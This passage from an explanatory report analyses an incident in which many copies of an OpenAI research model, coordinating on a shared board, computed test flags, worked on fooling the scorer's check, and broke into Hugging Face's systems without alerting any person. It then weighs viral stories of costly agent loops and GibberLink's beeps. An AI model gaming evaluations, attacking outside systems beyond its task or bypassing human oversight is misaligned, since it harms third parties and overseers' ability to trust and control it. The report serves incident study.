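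The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when an agent announced a riskier step and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

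Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. From the evening of July 9 until the attack, most of the activity on the board went into ways of fooling this check. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

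The mistake spread as planted errors do in experiments with agent teams, but the agents also had reasonable grounds for it. The task instructions warned that other methods would fail, and the published paper on ExploitGym seemed to confirm this. Agents could not easily test the belief, because an agent's run ended once it submitted an answer. They did correct mistakes they could test. When their machines kept resetting, an early theory was that the machines lacked memory, but it lost support after other agents reported resets without any shortage. Another agent predicted the time of the next wave of resets, and others rejected its theory when the wave did not come.

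### What the agents were looking for

The belief about the scorer helps to explain why the agents chose Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026) in July, instead described a search for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets.

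The best evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An AI model labeled the motives it found in the agents' reasoning, often several for one agent.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
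| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of them and solutions or records for about 30. The two accounts therefore overlap more than they conflict, especially since an agent might want another run's record to learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully. They found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

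### How the attack spread and ended

On July 9, the board's founder asked whether anyone had access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. Another agent took up the search and posted a way to get access the next day. Early on July 11, the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent reproduced the result and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. The higher figure covers 533 agents active during that period, some of which may have taken part only briefly.

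Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. Another continued but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). As with Doug's warning to Mira in *Agents of Chaos*, one agent's message could restrain another as well as encourage it.

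No agent alerted a person, and a search of the records found at most six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to report, and others took their concerns to the board instead.

Most of the agents in the attack stopped at about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, when many runs ended at once. They included all eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed the runs, but they do not know which one or why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and then stopped the evaluation.

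The board remained after the attack ended, and after July 13 a later group of agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it against OpenAI's own systems. Stopping the original agents was therefore not enough, because later agents could still read what they had written.

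### Recruitment or the same plan many times over

Messages on the board may have recruited agents that would not have attacked Hugging Face on their own. But almost all the agents were copies of one model with similar tasks, so they might have reached the same plan independently. One agent's reasoning for continuing fits both explanations: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The case for a common cause is strongest for the step before the attack, when agents went looking for help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

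(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. Two of them invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without any contact. The founder of the main board did not know about the earlier one. In May, agents in training had turned to Hugging Face for missing files, long before anyone on the July board suggested it.

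The timing on July 11 is better evidence of influence. Hundreds of agents changed direction within hours of a posted discovery, even though they had started at different times and had different budgets. If they had been planning independently, the changes should have been scattered over time. Some agents also gave in to direct pressure on a different project. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, but tried to put it off. Another told it that its own chances were already gone and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent's reasoning then turned in favor of going ahead, although the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

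Agents can also influence each other without persuasion. An agent that wanted to search Hugging Face from the start could do little until another posted a way in. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table cited an assignment and 21 a wish to help others, which suggests that information influenced agents more than orders or loyalty did. OpenAI says the causes were a combination of impossible tasks, a persistent model, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

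The investigators cannot separate these causes from the available records, which cover only agents that had used the board. They would need to compare these agents with others that had the same model, equally hard tasks and similar budgets but never saw the board. OpenAI could look for such agents among the tens of thousands it launched, though those that never found the board may have been less inclined to explore. Researchers could also run a partial test on the existing logs by comparing agents that had read the discovery by a given time with similar agents that had not yet read it.

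An experiment in a sealed copy of the environment would give a clearer answer. One group of agents would have no board, a second would see only technical findings, and a third would also see requests and reports of others joining. If 5, 60 and 90 percent of the agents in these groups attacked, information would account for 55 percentage points and encouragement for another 30. Each condition with a board would need many separate boards, because 700 agents reading the same board count as one case. Outsiders cannot currently run this test because OpenAI has closed off access to the research model.

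An apparent common cause in July may partly be the result of earlier influence between agents, through training. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes learned to use improvised channels during training, and that rewards had reinforced the habit. The research model had trained while the earlier board was available. An agent that benefited from another's message in May could therefore have helped make every copy of the model in July more likely to look for messages.

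### How far the evidence can be trusted

Most earlier accounts of runaway agents depend on one participant, such as Ratliff at HurumoAI or the agent Bob on GitHub. In this case the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. When the two companies compared their investigations, they found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account in both. This is strong evidence that the attack happened and that OpenAI's agents carried it out.

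The evidence on how the agents influenced each other comes only from OpenAI's records, but the investigators checked how complete those were. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched about 1,300 agent records for the source of each. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely author or script in six more. Before their later visits, the investigators had a set of about 285 records, which contained only about 30 percent of the activity related to the attack.

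Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR has said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include how the behavior arose in training. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free use of its models. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

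Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Counts of messages are therefore more reliable than judgments about the agents' motives or how well they cooperated.

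OpenAI's report is only partly independent, because it drew on the work of Wijk and colleagues. Redwood's web version is the same joint report rather than a separate source. The incident is also weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary products would behave this way, because OpenAI ran these agents without its usual safeguards. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in production cut attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold in preliminary tests. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that figure.

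## How far viral reports of agent loops can be trusted

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could compare two companies' records and read what the agents had written. But most people who hear that two agents ran up a huge bill by talking to each other have only the story, often from a blog post that summarizes another blog post. Ten such posts may all rest on one person's account, and if so, they are no stronger evidence than that account alone.

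### Five tests for a report

Five questions help to tell a strong report from a weak one:

- Did a named person see it happen? Someone who took part can answer questions, whereas nobody can question a consultant's unnamed client.
- Has anyone published logs or a bill? A bill can confirm the cost, but only logs can show that agents kept answering each other.
- Do the figures fit together? Weekly costs should add up to the total, and the dates should leave enough time for the events.
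- What does the source gain? A company that sells spending limits benefits from stories about overspending. Such a story may be true, but it needs more support.
- Did more than one agent take part, and did they keep going without people? In the false alarm before the nine-day relay, Shapira and colleagues found that a user had been prompting the agents, and on Moltbook it is often unclear whether a person or an agent chose what to post.

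Eisen's account of the $23 million book does well on these questions. He gave his name, recorded the prices himself, had no pricing software to sell, and worked out two rules that reproduce those prices.

### The $47,000 loop

The best-known story about a loop between agents comes from the engineer Teja Kusireddy. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* traces it to his 2025 article *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*, in the online publication Towards AI. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the account in detail. Kusireddy's team built four agents with LangChain, a popular framework, to help users research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the two continued for 11 days before anyone noticed. The team stopped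 them in the fourth week.

Unlike most viral stories, this one comes from a named engineer, Kusireddy, describing his own team's system. But *Runaway Tool Loops*, an entry in the software vendor PolicyLayer's database of attacks and failures, lists the story as only partly verified. PolicyLayer found several posts written as if by participants, though they seemed to share one original author. It found no named corporate victim and no conventional post-mortem, the report engineers write after a failure.

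The summaries contain no invoice or message log. The dashboards ZenML describes are mockups of a future product. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed repost by Data Party THU, includes sample code that sets up three agents for sales analysis. That code uses a different framework, CrewAI, so it is not the code that failed.

Readers can at least compare the reported costs with the total. The table's last column assumes the loop ended on the last day of week 4.

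| Week | Reported cost | Increase over the week before | Days of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $127 | | 0 |
| 2 | $891 | 7.0 times | 0 |
| 3 | $6,240 | 7.0 times | 4 |
| 4 | $18,400 | 2.9 times | 7 |
| Total | $25,658 | | 11 |

The weekly costs add up to $21,342 less than $47,000, a gap of 45 percent. One retelling, Okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs but gives no source. Data Party THU writes that the system "ultimately" cost $47,000 before the team shut it down, which could mean that spending continued into a fifth week. At the week 4 rate, another eight days would fill the gap. But ZenML says that the team stopped the loop in week 4 and describes the whole $47,000 as four weeks' cost.

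### Could two agents make costs grow sevenfold?

At a branching ratio of 1, only rereading makes the daily cost rise, and the total then grows roughly with the square of the time. For a loop with four days in week 3 and seven in week 4, the relative costs would be

Week 3: 4² = 16

Week 4: 11² − 4² = 105

That is a 6.6-fold increase, so two agents can produce nearly sevenfold growth when their loop starts partway through a week. They cannot do it twice in a row, because once the loop has run for a full week, the next week costs at most three times as much.

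The reported rise from week 3 to week 4 was 2.9 times. If every message had cost the same, it would have been 7/4, or 1.75 times. If caching or a limit on the conversation's length made rereading cheaper, the expected rise would be between 1.75 and 6.6 times, so these two weeks fit the story well.

The earlier sevenfold rise, from $127 to $891, needs another cause, because on these dates the loop had not begun. The loop could have started three days before the end of week 2 if it ended on the first day of week 4, but then a single day of looping would have to explain most of the $18,400. More users could easily account for a rise of $764, so this is more a gap in the explanation than a contradiction.

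ZenML's summary also includes another possible explanation for the larger increases. Among the seven kinds of failure Kusireddy had encountered or observed was one he called token explosion. Agents loaded entire sets of documentation for every request, which raised the tokens per request from an expected 1,000 to 45,000 and the daily cost from $30 to $1,350. This 45-fold increase is close to the 49-fold rise in weekly costs between weeks 1 and 3. If the loop and the token explosion affected the same system, the loop may have caused much less of the bill than the headline suggests.

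Two agents could have spent $47,000 in 11 days, though not by exchanging short questions. The cost depends on the model, which ZenML does not name. At Sonnet's price of $3 per million input tokens, rereading 100,000 tokens before each message costs 30 cents. At that price, the pair would have to send a message every six seconds, day and night, to reach $47,000, or about every 12 seconds to reach the $24,640 reported for weeks 3 and 4. Both rates are fast for models that must read so much and then write an answer, but a more expensive model could reach the same cost with far fewer messages.

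### What Kusireddy's company was selling

According to ZenML, the team spent six weeks building safeguards and then began developing a commercial platform, GetOnStack. The platform offers to deploy a group of agents with one command and to automatically set cost limits, cap loops and trace conversations, all safeguards the failed system lacked. The article included an invitation to join a private trial limited to 50 teams.

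An admission is normally more credible when it embarrasses whoever makes it, as with Anthropic's admission about its 50 subagents. This applies less to Kusireddy's, because his costly mistake was also good advertising for his product. In a Hacker News discussion that appears to concern his article, one commenter called it "simply embarrassing" and said that using it to sell a product would be disrespectful to developers. Another, a non-programmer, asked how anyone could go into production without precautions he had thought of within half a day.

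ZenML warns that the account is promotional. It adds that a loop going unnoticed for 11 days suggests poor basic monitoring, and that the team could have set time and spending limits with existing tools.

### How the story changed as it spread

Writers who retold the story often changed the date of the loop. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, puts it in November 2025, as do PolicyLayer and Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*. But the news site Tech Startups published its version on November 14, according to the source list in Goryachev (2026), *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*. If the six weeks of rebuilding came before the article, the loop must have ended by about October 3. November is probably when the story became popular.

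Accounts also differ on how long the incident lasted. ZenML reports $47,000 over four weeks, with a loop that lasted 11 days, while PolicyLayer reports "$47,000 in 11 days". PolicyLayer also places all four weekly costs before a shutdown "after 264 hours", but four weeks contain 672 hours. The 264 is 11 times 24, which Anhaia labels as his own arithmetic in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*. TinyFish also gives the figure, but without explaining it, which makes a rough duration look measured.

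The accounts also differ on what went wrong. In Carpenter's version, four agents entered a "retry loop". In tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug*, two agents kept passing the same conversation back and forth, each treating the other as the right one to handle it. Carpenter and TinyFish say the team had monitoring, and TinyFish adds that the team could see the problem but had no way to stop the agents through software. According to ZenML's summary, however, the team had neither cost monitoring nor any tool for following the conversation.

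According to Anhaia, Kusireddy mentioned four LangChain agents but not their roles, and the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary came from Tech Startups. Okodi says his names for the agents are illustrative. RapidFlow Automation presents the same roles as fact and adds that the team mistook the rising cost for user growth. Goryachev calls the story a "real documented incident" and says the task should have taken an afternoon.

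Anhaia was careful about the roles, but he added that the verifier kept asking the analyzer to clarify "section 3.2" with nearly the same input every time. Nothing in ZenML's summary supports the repeated wording. He concludes that a hash of each request would have caught the loop on the second round, but it would have missed the loop if the agents had reworded their requests, as the analyst and checker did when arguing over a March revenue figure. Invented details like this can lead developers to install the wrong safeguard.

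Several of these writers also had something to sell. Okodi is building a product for observing agents and concludes that the team lacked observability. Hall works on software that blocks an agent's tool calls once it exceeds a budget, and he concludes in *How to stop an AI agent from burning $47,000 in a loop* that the team lacked a hard limit outside the agent. Anhaia recommends his own guide to agents. Their advice may be sound, but they drew it from the same unverified account, so it does not count as separate findings from several teams.

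Sound research can also change in the retelling. Salim and colleagues found that code review used 59 percent of the tokens in one system across 30 small tasks. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* presents that figure as part of the waste in agents generally.

Kusireddy publicly reported the loop in 2025, and the mechanism he describes is realistic. Hou and colleagues found 14 confirmed cases of agent chats without a turn limit in public code, and Ratliff's agents at HurumoAI kept a discussion going until he intervened or his credit ran out. Nobody has shown that the loop cost $47,000, or that it caused most of the increase in spending. Anhaia says the number "is real" and PolicyLayer says it "appears to be genuine", but neither statement is supported by a bill. The story is reasonable evidence that teams can deploy agents without limits and fail to notice a loop, but its total should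 not go into any estimate of what loops cost.

### GibberLink and the switch to beeps

In February 2025, a video showed two voice agents discussing a hotel booking for a wedding. When the caller said it was an AI and learned that the hotel's agent was one too, they switched from English to rapid beeps. Many viewers thought the agents had invented a private language.

The first source is GibberLink, a demonstration that Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built at a hackathon in London. They published the code. They had instructed the agents to switch from speech to beeps when they recognized that they were talking to another AI, and had given them ggwave, an existing open-source program that turns text into sound and back, to do it. Anyone with ggwave could read the messages.

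GibberLink has named authors, public code and two agents, and it is good evidence that developers can make voice agents communicate this way. It is not evidence of spontaneous behavior or a runaway exchange, because the call had a purpose and the developers had arranged its most striking moment in advance, much as the tester arranged the relay between Ash and Flux.

### Large bills without a loop

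A large bill proves less than it seems to, even with a named owner. Tokita, in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill*, reports that Peter Steinberger's open-source project OpenClaw used $1,305,088.81 of OpenAI's services in one month in 2026. The project ran 100 agents at once on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, which works out as follows:

603 billion tokens / 7.6 million requests ≈ 79,000 tokens per request

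$1,305,089 / 603 billion tokens ≈ $2.16 per million tokens

Both results are reasonable for coding agents that reread long histories. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, so his project's spending may not be typical of an outside customer's. The bill is almost 28 times the one in Kusireddy's story, but 100 agents working for a month are enough to explain it. Tokita presents it as the cost of running agents, not as the result of a loop.

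The same comparison is useful for another 2026 story, in which a Codex run reportedly started 826 tasks and cost $78,000, or about $94 per task. OpenClaw's agents cost about $18 an hour each, so $94 would pay for roughly five hours of one agent's work. Long but otherwise ordinary tasks could therefore produce such a bill.

A screenshot of the total number of tasks does not show how they began. If one agent started all 826, it made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic's lead agent with its 50 subagents, and a cap on how many tasks it could start would have contained the problem. If the tasks started one another, the branching ratio would apply and the number could have kept growing. A log of which task started which would distinguish the two cases.

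The story of a $500 million monthly bill for Claude has weaker support. According to headlines collected by the news aggregator Feedbagel, it comes from an AI consultant who told Axios about a corporate client that had reportedly given employees licenses without usage limits. Neither the headlines nor the aggregator's summaries name the company, so outsiders cannot check this second-hand account. At OpenClaw's rate, spending $500 million in a month would take about 38,000 agents running around the clock. A company with 50,000 employees would have to spend $10,000 on each, so only a very large organization could run up such a bill by accident.

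The reported cause also did not involve agents answering each other. Hall mentions the bill alongside the $47,000 loop, as if both were examples of the same problem. He adds that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. Both companies may have needed better spending controls, but thousands of employees using a tool heavily can exceed a budget without any loop.

A report from Google Cloud and its security business Mandiant describes an accounting agent that kept retrying an operation. Only one agent was involved, so the case resembles the faulty file-writing commands in Gumaan's experiment rather than the overnight conversations in Project Vend. A limit on retries would address the problem.

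### Which stories get told

Dramatic stories spread further than dull ones. Journalists have little to write about a loop that costs $12 and ends at a turn limit, and vendors cannot use it to advertise a spending cap. The dozen retellings of Kusireddy's story cited here also describe a single event, but a reader who saw five of them under different titles, with different dates and causes, might well count five incidents. Carpenter calls such bills a "rite of passage" for engineering teams, but they can easily seem common because the same stories are repeated.

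Companies also have reasons not to report loops. A public account of a loop that went unnoticed could worry customers and investors, and the engineers responsible may prefer not to write one. RapidFlow Automation, an agency that promotes its own more careful designs, claims that most teams "quietly absorb these losses". This is plausible, but the agency gives no data.

Some loops probably go unnoticed even by the companies running them. Splunk cites a survey of 500 engineering leaders by CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud costs, which found that average AI spending had reached roughly $85,500 a month. A $500 loop would add 0.6 percent to such a bill, less than use ordinarily varies from month to month. A $47,000 loop would increase the bill by more than half and should be hard to miss. Unnoticed loops are therefore likely to be cheap, at least at companies that check their bills.

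Small losses sometimes become public. Fortune's *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (2026) reports a chief executive's first-hand account of an agent that wasted $1,000 in tokens. The story ends less dramatically than most, since the owner noticed the problem himself. However, it involves only one agent, so it is not evidence of loops between agents.

These biases work in opposite directions, and readers cannot tell from the number of published stories which is stronger. They would see one story if ten companies had loops and one in ten wrote about it, or if a thousand companies had loops and one in a thousand did.

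Incident databases have the same weakness. They can preserve details and link duplicate reports, but they include only the cases somebody submitted, not the deployments in which nothing happened. PolicyLayer's entry lists "five- and six-figure bills" among the effects of runaway loops but describes only the $47,000 incident. CloudZero's survey has a known number of respondents, but its published figures cover how much they spend, not whether agents wasted the money.

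Readers can also mistake failure rates from research for rates of looping. After the $47,000 story, Goryachev cites the finding by Cemri and colleagues that multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of tasks. Those figures cover every kind of failure in the tests, including wrong answers from agents that stopped on time.

Companies that provide models or host agents can better measure how often loops occur. They could count the multi-agent runs that reached a limit on steps, time or spending, and divide by the total number of runs. Some of those runs would be long but useful, so the companies would have to read a random sample to find out how many were loops. They would also need to sample runs that ended normally, since a loop can be spread over many short runs.
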